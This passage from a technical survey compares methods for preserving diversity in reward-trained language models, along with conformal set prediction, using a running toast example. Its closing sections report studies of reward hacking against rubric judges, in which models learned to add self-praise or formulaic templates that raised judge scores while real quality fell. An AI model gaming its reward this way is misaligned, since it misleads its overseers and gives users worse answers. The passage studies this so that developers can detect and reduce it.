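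log Z_π − τ · KL(u ‖ q),

where u is the uniform distribution over correct responses and τ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it.

In practice, UCPO runs GRPO and divides the advantage of the correct responses differently. If n sampled responses are correct, response i receives the share

w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ · [1/π(y_i)] / Σ_j [1/π(y_j)].

The earlier group of eight toasts had five copies of y1, two of y2 and one wedding toast. GRPO gives the copies of y1 a combined advantage of 1.89 and the copies of y2 a combined advantage of 0.76. With τ = 0.5, for example, UCPO changes these to 1.55 and 1.10. The total and the treatment of the wedding toast stay the same.

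y3 and y4 get nothing because the model didn't sample them. UCPO can strengthen a rare answer when it turns up, but it can't recover one that has stopped appearing. Like MARA, it also measures rarity by the probability of the exact text. Two correct solutions of several hundred tokens can easily differ in probability by a factor of a million, and the formula then gives almost the whole τ share to the less likely one.

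Lochab and colleagues trained three models on about 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five sets of mathematics questions. They also tested five other methods for preserving diversity. The table gives averages over the five test sets, in percent.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO | Pass@64, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75 | 39.71 | 74.81 | 78.27 | 77.86 |
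| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38 | 47.62 | 79.69 | 83.30 | 83.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05 | 33.94 | 68.37 | 73.19 | 72.40 |

UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Pass@1 stayed about the same for the two larger models but fell by two points for the smallest. UCPO's leads over the best competing method are very small. Two of the test sets are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 0.67 points, which is more than UCPO's lead on either DeepSeek model. The often-quoted 10-point gain on AIME 2024 represents three more problems solved.

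There is stronger evidence that UCPO gives up less pass@1 than those methods. Its pass@1 was higher than that of the method closest to it on pass@64, by 4.6 points on the smallest model, 1.2 on the middle one and 1.9 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Lochab and colleagues measured variety more directly, as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that did not appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. The share averaged 0.182 with GRPO, 0.215 with UCPO and 0.154 with an ordinary entropy bonus, so the entropy bonus reduced variety among correct solutions compared with GRPO. A different expression doesn't always mean a different method, but the measure does exclude wrong answers.

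### IPS-GRPO

Sinha and colleagues, in work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, correct for popularity in the reward itself. Their method, IPS-GRPO (for inverse probability scaling), divides the reward for an outcome o by how common that outcome is:

scaled reward = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε),

where p̂(o) is the outcome's share of the sampled group and ε is a small number that prevents extreme rewards. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

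If the outcome is the meaning class and the reward is pass or fail, the joke in the same group of eight toasts has a share of 5/8 and a scaled reward of 1.6. Thanks have a share of 2/8 and a scaled reward of 4, and the wedding toast gets 0. The group average is 2, so the joke is below average even though it passed. After the usual standardization, its advantage is −0.32, compared with 1.58 for thanks. IPS-GRPO therefore discourages common answers more strongly than UCPO, which never gives a correct response a negative advantage. Once all acceptable classes are equally common, they have the same scaled reward, and IPS-GRPO stops favoring some over others.

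IPS-GRPO depends on outcomes repeating within a group. *MIPS* (2026), a follow-up paper, notes that when the space of outcomes is large, the model rarely produces the same outcome twice in a group. If none repeats, every outcome gets an estimated probability of 1/G, where G is the group size, whatever its true probability. Dividing by 1/G multiplies every reward by G, and GRPO's standardization cancels that factor, apart from any effect of ε, so IPS-GRPO reduces to ordinary GRPO. This would happen in almost every group if a developer treated each exact wording of a story as an outcome, so the developer has to sort stories into classes first. *MIPS* instead proposes estimating each outcome's probability without counting repeats.

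Sinha and colleagues ran their most controlled test on a grid, where an agent moves step by step and receives a reward for the cell in which it stops. The two-dimensional grid has four separate regions of high reward, and the target distribution gives each cell a probability proportional to its reward. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, as did FlowRL, which is designed to match a reward-based distribution directly. IPS-GRPO covered all four regions and reduced the distance from the target by 89%. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 such regions, it reduced the distance by only 29%.

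They also report less collapse than the baselines and equal or better performance on molecule generation and on HypoSpace, a language model benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same evidence. HypoSpace more closely matches an acceptable set, since any hypothesis that fits the evidence is correct and the benchmark can check the fit.

### DivPO and creative tasks

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked on creative tasks from the start. Their method, DivPO, builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Developers often take the highest-scoring response in a batch as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. DivPO uses a different rule to choose the pair.

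1. The model generates a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Responses within ρ percent of the score range from the top form the chosen pool, and those within ρ percent from the bottom form the rejected pool.
3. The most distinctive response in the chosen pool becomes the preferred one.
4. The least distinctive response in the rejected pool becomes the rejected one.

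A developer can measure how distinctive a response is by how improbable it is under the model, by how rare its words are in the pool, or by having another language model judge its distinctiveness.

If the pool contains all five toasts and ρ is 10%, the chosen pool holds y1 to y4 and the rejected pool holds the wedding toast. With the probability measure, DivPO prefers y4 to the wedding toast, whereas ordinary DPO would prefer y2. This pair does not directly lower the probability of the overused joke y1. If the pool contains only the four good toasts and ρ is 50%, DivPO prefers y4 to y1, which directly lowers the probability of y1.

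DivPO classes responses as high-scoring or low-scoring relative to one another, so it always rejects something, even when every response is good enough. Lanchantin and colleagues want all high-scoring responses to have similar probabilities, but they don't derive the distribution that the method reaches, so uniformity is an aim rather than a proven result.

Their first task had a real pass/fail boundary. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. A response passed if it was valid JSON, a standard data format, with all three. They drew 10,000 responses from each model and divided the number of different values that appeared by the number of valid responses.

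| Model | Different values, average of the three attributes | Valid responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100.0% |
| DPO, new samples at each step | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, fixed samples | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO, new samples at each step | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The DivPO rows use word frequency as the measure of distinctiveness. DivPO also made the most common values less frequent. Before training, the model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Scores from a reward model hardly changed. The effect is large, but the researchers trained and tested on the same single prompt, so a model could do well by learning to vary three fields in one form.

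The next task was to list five words for a story with a given title, using 5,000 titles for training and 1,000 for testing. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO with ρ = 30% produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a 6.4% lower reward score. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, and 16 lists from the DivPO model contained 58. The average score was the same for both models' lists.

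DivPO also increased reward by 39.6% over the untrained model. Some of that gain probably comes from following instructions, because any list without exactly five words scored zero. Measuring distinctiveness by model probability increased the number of different words by 35.1% over the untrained model, compared with 15.7% for word frequency and 2% for a language model judge. All three also improved reward.

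The gains were much smaller for complete stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave the word lists to the untrained Llama model and had it write a one-paragraph story from each. Sixteen stories per title contained an average of 814 different words when the lists came from DivPO with ρ = 30%, compared with 708 for DPO and 766 for the untrained model's own lists. DivPO's total was 15% higher than DPO's, with a 2.3% lower reward score. Because the model that wrote the stories had no DivPO training, the experiment tests whether varied prompts lead to varied stories, not whether DivPO can train a model to write varied stories itself.

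### Rewards that depend on the whole group

Later work on open-ended writing has mostly added diversity to the reward. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains with GRPO and uses a language model to identify each story's genre, style, tone and named entities, including the main characters. A story gets a higher reward when these differ from those of the other stories in its group. The paper rejects simple measures of wording because a model can learn to game them. Its method comes closer to comparing meaning classes than counting different words does, although two stories with different genres and names can still have the same plot.

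*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons instead of a numerical quality score. A judge compares responses in pairs, with the order swapped to cancel any preference for the first or second position, and a second reward encourages responses in a group to differ in meaning. The paper reports better quality and more variety than strong reinforcement learning baselines on role-playing. However, pairwise comparisons don't set a quality threshold, so the method doesn't define the boundary of an acceptable set.

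Adding diversity to the reward can fail for a purely mathematical reason. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies the reward

r_k = q_k · (1 + λ · D_k),

where q_k is the quality of response k, D_k is its average distance from the other responses in the group and λ sets the weight on diversity. An earlier method, DARLING, uses a reward of this form.

In a group of two responses, each is equally far from the other, so the diversity term multiplies both rewards by the same factor. GRPO's standardization cancels that factor, so the diversity term has no effect, and the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1 no matter how different they are. If the model samples y1 and y2, training pushes it toward y2 because y2 scores 0.02 higher. With a pass/fail quality score, two passing toasts get equal rewards, so training pushes the model toward neither.

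The tests used the NoveltyBench prompts, with ten samples per prompt and three training runs for each group size. GRPO collapsed in all three runs with groups of two, and giving diversity more weight sped up the collapse. The paper's alternative, Team-GRPO, uses the same reward but optimizes the group as a set. It still averaged 4.56 distinct answers per ten samples and scored above both GRPO and the starting model on a measure that combines novelty with quality, but the average quality of a single response fell by 0.53 points. In a further comparison, Team-GRPO produced 2.09 more distinct answers than GRPO with groups of two and 1.34 more with groups of eight.

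### How much carries over to writing

The mathematical results depend on an exact check. A developer who trains a model to write needs a rubric or a reward cutoff instead, and every method above will treat errors in that rubric or cutoff as correct. These errors matter most for methods that aim at equal probabilities.

Coverage is also less useful in writing, because nobody wants to read 256 stories to find a good one. The number of different ideas in a handful of drafts matters more to a writer. The best direct evidence on that comes from the two experiments that counted distinct answers. MARA gained between a quarter and three-quarters of a distinct answer per prompt over RLOO, and Team-GRPO gained one or two in ten over GRPO. Both experiments used open-ended requests, but reward models and other automatic measures judged the answers, so the results can't establish that readers would find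 the extra ones good.

Developers can reasonably conclude that reward training doesn't have to make a model's writing repetitive, and that preventing repetition can have little downside. There is too little evidence to say which method does this best for stories or speeches. The evidence does suggest measuring variety by meaning class, because MARA, UCPO and DivPO (when it uses its probability measure) all reward unlikely wording, which is much easier to produce than a new idea.

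| Method | Boundary | Sampling rule | Test domain | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | Lean's verdict | filtered reference distribution | formal proofs | pass@256 of 88.5%, against 81.0% for GRPO | pass@1 of 62.0%, against 70.0% |
| MARA | score cutoff or exact check | uniform over responses | chat, molecules | 4.1 to 4.6 distinct chat answers, against 3.9 for RLOO | slightly lower training reward; fewer dissimilar molecules in one comparison |
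| UCPO | correct final answer | uniform over correct responses | mathematics | 3.5 to 4.8 points of pass@64 over GRPO | 2 points of pass@1 on the smallest model |
| IPS-GRPO | none needed; a pass/fail reward supplies one | proportional to reward, by outcome | grids, hypotheses, molecules | 89% closer to the target than GRPO on the small grid, 29% on the large one | needs outcomes that repeat within a group |
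| DivPO, ρ = 30% | share of the score range, or valid format | none derived; aims at equal probabilities | personas, story keywords | 74.6% more different keywords than DPO | 6.4% lower reward score |
| Team-GRPO | none; graded quality | none stated; rewards quality and distance | open-ended prompts | 1.3 to 2.1 more distinct answers in ten than GRPO | 0.53 points of quality per response |

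## Returning several acceptable answers at once

The training methods described so far change which toast a user is likely to see, but each reply still contains only one. A system can also return several candidates and let the user choose, an approach called set-valued prediction. The usual measure of success is coverage, the probability that the set contains at least one acceptable answer.

Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A diagnostic system that lists every known disease always includes the right one, but the list is useless. The practical problem is to reach a chosen level of coverage with the smallest possible set.

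### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to decide how large each set has to be. For a classifier that names the species in a photo, the common "split" version works as follows.

1. The developer sets aside n labelled photos that played no part in training. These are the calibration examples.
2. For each one, the developer computes a nonconformity score, which is high when the classifier finds the true label implausible. One minus the label's predicted probability is a typical choice.
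3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the accepted error rate.
4. For a new photo, the system returns every label that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration photos and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new photo comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, although its sets will need to be larger.

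The guarantee fails if new cases differ from the calibration examples. It is also only an average. If 80% of photos are easy and always covered, and the other 20% are covered half the time, overall coverage is still 90%.

Text is harder to handle because no system can score every possible response. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that a correct answer also has many equivalent wordings, so there is no single true label whose probability could serve as the score.

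### Conformal Language Modeling

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) build the set from samples to avoid scoring every response. They assume that an "admission function" can determine whether a response is good enough, which makes the function a boundary in the sense used here. They need this function only during calibration. For a new prompt, the procedure has three adjustable thresholds.

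1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Reject it if its estimated quality is below λ₂ or if it is too similar to a candidate already in the set, meaning that the similarity exceeds λ₁. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if the estimated confidence that the set contains an acceptable response has reached λ₃. Otherwise sample again, up to a limit of 20 in the experiments.

The estimates in steps 2 and 3 can be crude, because calibration measures how well the whole procedure works. The developer runs the procedure on calibration prompts with many combinations of thresholds and counts how often each combination produces a set with no acceptable response. The developer then uses a statistical test to check whether so few failures could plausibly have occurred if the true failure rate were above the target ε.

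With 200 calibration prompts and a target of 10%, a combination can fail at most 12 times and still pass this test at the 5% level. A procedure with a true failure rate of 10% would have 12 or fewer failures only 3.2% of the time. If the developer tests many combinations, some will pass by luck, so the method corrects for the number of tests. Among the combinations that pass, it picks one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. If none passes, it gives no guarantee.

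The result is

P[ P(the set contains an acceptable response) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new prompts, and the outer one is over random draws of the calibration sample. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at most one calibration sample in 20 would produce thresholds that fail on more than 10% of prompts.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and average failure rates stayed at or below the target in all three. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets that averaged less than half the size of those from a rule that kept the first k samples. Most of that reduction probably came from rejecting duplicates, since the first-k rule produced sets of similar size once it rejected them too. The probability-based rules mainly reduced the number of samples needed.

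The guarantee covers only what the admission function measures. A news summary counted as acceptable if its word overlap with a human summary reached 0.35 on a standard scale, so the method guarantees only that much overlap.

### One good answer or all good answers

Coverage does not mean that every answer in the set is good. Quach and colleagues illustrate their stopping rule with a simple case in which each draw is independently acceptable with a known probability p. The number of draws needed for a failure rate of at most ε is then

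k = ⌈log ε / log(1 − p)⌉.

For p = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, this gives five draws. They contain at least one acceptable answer with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92, but all five are acceptable with probability 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01. More draws raise the first probability and lower the second.

| Draws | At least one acceptable, p = 0.4 | All acceptable, p = 0.4 | At least one acceptable, p = 0.9 | All acceptable, p = 0.9 |
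|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | almost 1 | 0.35 |

The columns for p = 0.9 describe the toast prompt. A list of five toasts almost certainly contains a good one, but 41% of such lists also include at least one wedding toast.

Someone choosing a toast from a list needs only a guarantee that at least one is good, because they will notice and ignore any that don't suit the occasion. A patient who reads five statements about a drug probably can't spot the false one, so every statement has to be right. A user who is shown a single answer needs that answer to be acceptable. If each of five independent draws is acceptable with probability p = 0.4, the set contains an acceptable answer 92% of the time, but a draw picked at random from it is acceptable only 40% of the time. The system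 can use the set's higher coverage to improve a single answer only if it has a reliable check, as in sampling until one response passes.

Some conformal methods control the quality of each item. Quach and colleagues split the sampled responses into sentences and keep those with a confidence score above a calibrated threshold. For a new prompt, the sentences kept are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. An empty selection would also meet this guarantee, so they choose the threshold that keeps the most sentences while still meeting it. A developer could apply the same filter to whole toasts. Other methods remove unsupported claims from a single response, but Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* that what remains can be vague.

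A system that shows one answer can also decline to reply. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* describes an approach that limits the probability that the model both answers and is wrong. A user who receives an answer needs a stronger guarantee, a limit on the error rate among the answers shown. If a model answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong, it answers wrongly on only 10% of all questions, but half the answers users see are wrong.

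### When no acceptable answer turns up

A set built from samples can't contain an answer that the model never sampled. Li and colleagues estimate the resulting limit on coverage before they calibrate anything. They draw K responses to each of n calibration questions and count the questions for which none is acceptable. The lowest achievable failure rate is roughly

(number of questions with no acceptable response) / (n + 1).

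If 300 of 2,000 questions have no acceptable response, the floor is about 15%, and no choice of threshold can give 90% coverage. (The published theorem sets the floor slightly too low, since the calibration rule needs one more failure in the numerator, but with 2,000 questions the difference is 0.05 percentage points.)

As expected, in tests with five models and six question sets, coverage generally fell short when the target was below the floor and was close to or above the target otherwise. More samples lowered the floor, with diminishing returns. An answer counted as acceptable if it was similar enough to a reference answer, so the results depend on the similarity cutoff, and a stricter cutoff raised the floor.

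Li and colleagues also compare how often the samples include an acceptable answer with how often the model's most likely answer is correct. They call this comparison fair because a user can always take the highest-scoring member of the set, but that member has no coverage guarantee of its own. The comparison shows how much a good selector could improve accuracy, but such a selector still has to be built.

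*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows how restrictive the limit can be on factual questions. Each model wrote five versions of a question and answered each version ten times. The method grouped the 50 answers by meaning and calibrated sets for 90% coverage. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and dataset reached the target. In 16 of the 18, coverage exactly equalled the share of questions whose reference answer had appeared among the samples. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, that share was 36.7%. A model four times as large did no better on SimpleQA, at 36.6%. Across all the questions, the larger model's share was 66.0% and the smaller model's was 61.1%.

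A system can add "none of these" to the set to warn that the correct answer may be missing. Azizi trained a detector for missing answers, and coverage rose to 92% when a correct warning counted as a success. But the detector warned on 46% of questions, and only 57% of those warnings were correct.

Creative requests tend to have the opposite problem, which is too little variety. The toast model's first draft is good 90% of the time, so a procedure with a 10% error target can stop after one draft, usually the alarm-clock joke. Conformal methods aim for small sets, and rejecting duplicates only prevents repetition within a set. A developer who wants a varied list has to require a minimum number of meaning classes as well as coverage.

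### Training a model to write a list

Independent sampling wastes effort when a model keeps reaching the same answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to reason once and then write K different answers. The reward counts how many are correct:

R(A) = Σ 1[a_i is in the set of correct answers], summed over i = 1, …, K.

A separate formatting reward discourages repeated answers. For the toasts, a list of y1, y2 and y4 gets a reward of 3, and replacing y4 with the wedding toast lowers it to 2. If a question has only one correct answer, the reward is the same as for pass@K, and wrong answers in the remaining places don't lower it. The reward therefore encourages more good answers on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a list contains at least one good answer or that all its answers are good.

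The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give three answers at a time. In the diagnosis task, the model names plausible diseases given a patient's symptoms, and in the programming task, it writes short Python functions.

| Task and method | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of a single answer | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: single-answer training, three samples | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
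| Diagnosis: single-answer training, prompted for a list | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Diagnosis: multi-answer training | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Programming: single-answer training, three samples | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Programming: single-answer training, prompted for a list | 0.95 | 35% | 695 |
| Programming: multi-answer training | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

Models trained to give several answers at once found more correct answers than either alternative and used about half as many tokens as separate sampling. When each model gave 30 answers per patient on the diagnosis task, the multi-answer model named about eight different diseases and the ordinary model about four. But the first diagnosis in the multi-answer model's list was right less often than a single sample from the ordinary model. A doctor reviewing several possibilities would probably prefer the list, while someone who will see only one diagnosis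 is better served by the ordinary model.

The variety in the programs is less impressive, because Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In the paper's example, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, with the steps arranged differently. A user would probably call these the same method.

Another version also has the model state its confidence in each answer and subtracts the average squared error of those confidences from the reward. On diagnosis, this cut the average gap between a set's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 0.13 to 0.02. On trivia questions with missing information, the gap was still 0.44. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer.

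A model could still give everyone the same three good toasts in the same order and earn the full reward every time. An application can vary the replies between users by showing each user a random item from the list.

### Asking for several answers

A developer can also get a list from an existing model by prompting it. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this.

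- Parallel sampling sends the same prompt several times, and no response depends on another.
- Enumeration asks for several different responses in one reply.
- Iterative sampling asks for one response at a time and includes the earlier ones in each new prompt.

The researchers tested five Qwen3 models on GSM8K, where each problem has one answer but often several ways to reach it. They used another model to extract the arithmetic steps from each solution, then measured the share of steps in each set of solutions that were distinct. The table gives average accuracy, followed by this share.

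| Model | Parallel | Enumeration | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91%, 33% | 90%, 56% | 87%, 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91%, 35% | 90%, 64% | 91%, 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94%, 32% | 92%, 57% | 73%, 59% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92%, 48% | 90%, 61% | 89%, 56% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89%, 31% | 73%, 65% | 87%, 62% |

Both alternatives to parallel sampling increased variety for every model, usually with little loss of accuracy. In two cases accuracy fell sharply, to 73%, which is a reason to test a prompt on the model that will use it. Troshin and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to answers their software could not read.

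The figures somewhat overstate how well enumeration works, because a smaller set has fewer chances to repeat a step. The prompt didn't say how many solutions to give, and the models averaged between 2.3 and 3.9 readable ones, compared with more than four for the other methods. The distinct share is 50% for two identical solutions but only 20% for five. The evidence for iterative sampling is stronger because its sets were about as large as those from parallel sampling.

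The methods also differ in how much computation and time they need. Parallel samples can run at the same time on separate processors. Enumeration needs only one call and can reuse the same reasoning for every answer, but the reply is longer. Iterative sampling needs a new call for each answer, and each call can start only after the previous one finishes.

### Verbalized Sampling

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asks the model to sample five responses, either from the full distribution or from responses with a probability below some limit, such as 0.10, and to give a numerical probability for each.

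They motivate the prompt with a further explanation of diversity collapse, which they call typicality bias. If human raters prefer familiar text, the reward includes a bonus for it:

r(y) = r_true(y) + a · log π_ref(y),

where a measures the strength of the bias. In 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct, the more typical response tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. Training on this reward with a KL penalty gives

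π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + a/β.

So even if two toasts are equally good, training widens the gap between how often the model generates each one. With γ = 2, the alarm-clock joke y1 would rise from 67% of the good toasts to 88%.

The researchers argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but gives something close to the range of jokes it learned before the training that collapsed it when asked for a distribution. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for US states were close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. This narrow test does not show that a stated probability of 0.08 for a story is informative.

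Verbalized Sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as asking for one response at a time on an embedding-based measure of diversity for poems, stories and jokes. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
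| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list provided more than 90% of the gain for jokes, but for poems and stories, most of the gain came only when the prompt also asked for probabilities. Both kinds of list somewhat lowered quality, as judged by a language model, especially in smaller models.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently tested Verbalized Sampling and found little benefit over a plain request to list all the answers. The test used simple questions with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers that appeared among up to 100 responses. Adding probabilities to the paper's own list prompt raised this share from 92.4% to 93.8% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 89.3% for Llama and 77.6% for GPT-4o. A plain request in the same system-prompt format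 reached 83.0% and 76.3%, so the format apparently mattered more than the probabilities. These questions have short answers that are easy to list, so the results don't rule out a gain for poems and stories.

Prompting also doesn't recover all the variety lost in post-training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some of a trained model's layers to their state before post-training, then gave the unmodified and restored models the same Verbalized Sampling prompt. The restored models gave more varied answers in all three model families and remained highly accurate.

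The boundary also matters more when a model can be asked for improbable responses. In the toast example, y3, y4 and the wedding toast each have a reference probability below 0.15. A model that sampled only from responses below that limit, in exact proportion to their reference probabilities, would give the retiree a wedding toast half the time.

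## Boundary errors, gaming and the case for the best answer

Any real boundary will accept some bad responses and reject some good ones. The sampling rule determines how much damage the accepted bad responses do, but it can't recover the good ones the boundary rejected.

### Bad responses that pass

Suppose the judge overlooks the occasion and accepts the wedding toast, y5, so all five toasts count as acceptable. The filtered reference distribution then returns y5 10% of the time, as the reference model does. The uniform rule over strings returns it 20% of the time, and a rule that gives each meaning class equal probability returns it 25% of the time.

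The difference can be far larger when the errors are rare. In an invented case, the judge accepts 100 good responses with a total reference probability of 0.90, along with 100 bad ones with a total of 0.001. The share of bad responses is

0.001 / (0.90 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1% under the filtered reference distribution

100 / (100 + 100) = 50% under the uniform rule over strings.

Filtering weights each wrongly accepted string by how likely the reference model is to produce it, whereas the uniform rule weights all accepted strings equally, so its error rate depends on how many different bad strings pass. Bad strings usually far outnumber good ones, so a uniform rule over strings needs a judge that almost never accepts a bad one. MARA and UCPO carry a similar risk because they give extra reward to rare text that passes, and that text may be rare because it is wrong.

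Filtering isn't always safe either. Let a be the fraction of the reference model's bad output that the judge accepts, and r the fraction of its good output that the judge rejects. Bad responses then make up

a(1 − Z) / [a(1 − Z) + (1 − r)Z]

of everything that passes. With a = 0.10 and r = 0.05, this is 1.2% for the toast prompt, where Z is 0.90, but 91% for a prompt where Z is 0.01. A judge that works well on easy prompts can be nearly useless on hard ones.

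*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on individual rubric criteria. It compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table gives errors as a share of all criteria.

| Judge | Medical, wrongly met | Medical, wrongly unmet | Science, wrongly met | Science, wrongly unmet |
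|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All three judges are too lenient more often than too strict. The frontier models make mistakes, but they agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

### Good responses that fail

If the judge instead rejects the travel wish, y4, every rule that stays inside the set gives it zero probability. This loss is easy to miss because the measured acceptance mass drops only from 0.90 to 0.88, even though one of the three acceptable kinds of toast has disappeared. Unusual responses are probably the most at risk of wrongful rejection, because rubric writers are less likely to have anticipated them. The low rates of wrongly unmet criteria in the table are averages, so they don't show whether most of these errors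 affect unusual responses.

Training makes the error hard to undo. Once a model has stopped producing travel wishes, correcting the rubric won't bring them back unless the developer returns to an earlier version of the model.

A softer boundary offers some protection. With a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty of β = 0.42, training makes each rejected toast about 11 times rarer relative to the accepted ones, so y4 would still appear about once in 490 replies. The drawback is that a wedding toast would also appear about once in 98 replies.

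A second judge could also help if the developer accepts any response that either judge passes. If each judge wrongly and independently rejects an unusual toast half the time, both reject it only a quarter of the time. But more bad responses will pass too, and judges often make the same mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found. Having people read a sample of rejected drafts is more reliable, starting with meaning classes in which the judge has accepted nothing.

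### How a pass mark changes the incentive to game

Gaming occurs when training raises a judge's scores without improving the responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) induced gaming deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a judge a known preference, such as one for responses that praise themselves, and added 0.5 to the score of each response that satisfied it.

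In the toast example, such a bonus would give a maximizer a reason to add self-praise to every reply. With a pass mark of 0.75, the four good toasts already pass and would gain nothing from self-praise, but the wedding toast would rise from 0.30 to 0.80 and earn full reward. A pass mark therefore removes the incentive to game the score only for responses that would pass anyway.

Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on two sets of prompts with each of four planted preferences, and gaming appeared in six of the eight settings. On the medical prompts, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 when no preference was planted, but lowered it to 36.1 with the preference for self-praise.

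On the instruction-following prompts, gaming began after 116 steps when the judge was biased towards certain words, but only after 478 when it was biased towards self-praise. Early in training, responses containing those words were slightly more likely than others to be good, while self-praising responses were much less likely to be. The researchers suggest that ordinary learning spreads a trick that tends to appear in good responses.

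### Gaming with graded rubrics

Gaming also occurs without planted preferences. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to HealthBench's hard questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In a second run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge's scores were lower, but not why they fell while the training judge's rose.

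The model's responses also became formulaic late in training. Gaming can therefore cause diversity collapse by itself, because a template that gets a high score from the judge on one prompt often gets one on other prompts too.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no trick raised the reward every time. In the science run, dropping about half of the criteria left the model near 53% instead of 46% and kept its responses more varied. This method works with a weighted sum, but it needs care with a pass mark. If the developer drops two of the five toast criteria at random and requires the other three, the wedding toast passes whenever "suits a retirement" is one of the two dropped, which happens 40% of the time. Mandatory criteria should therefore never be dropped. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing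 defects in the rubric before training, which a developer can combine with dropping criteria.

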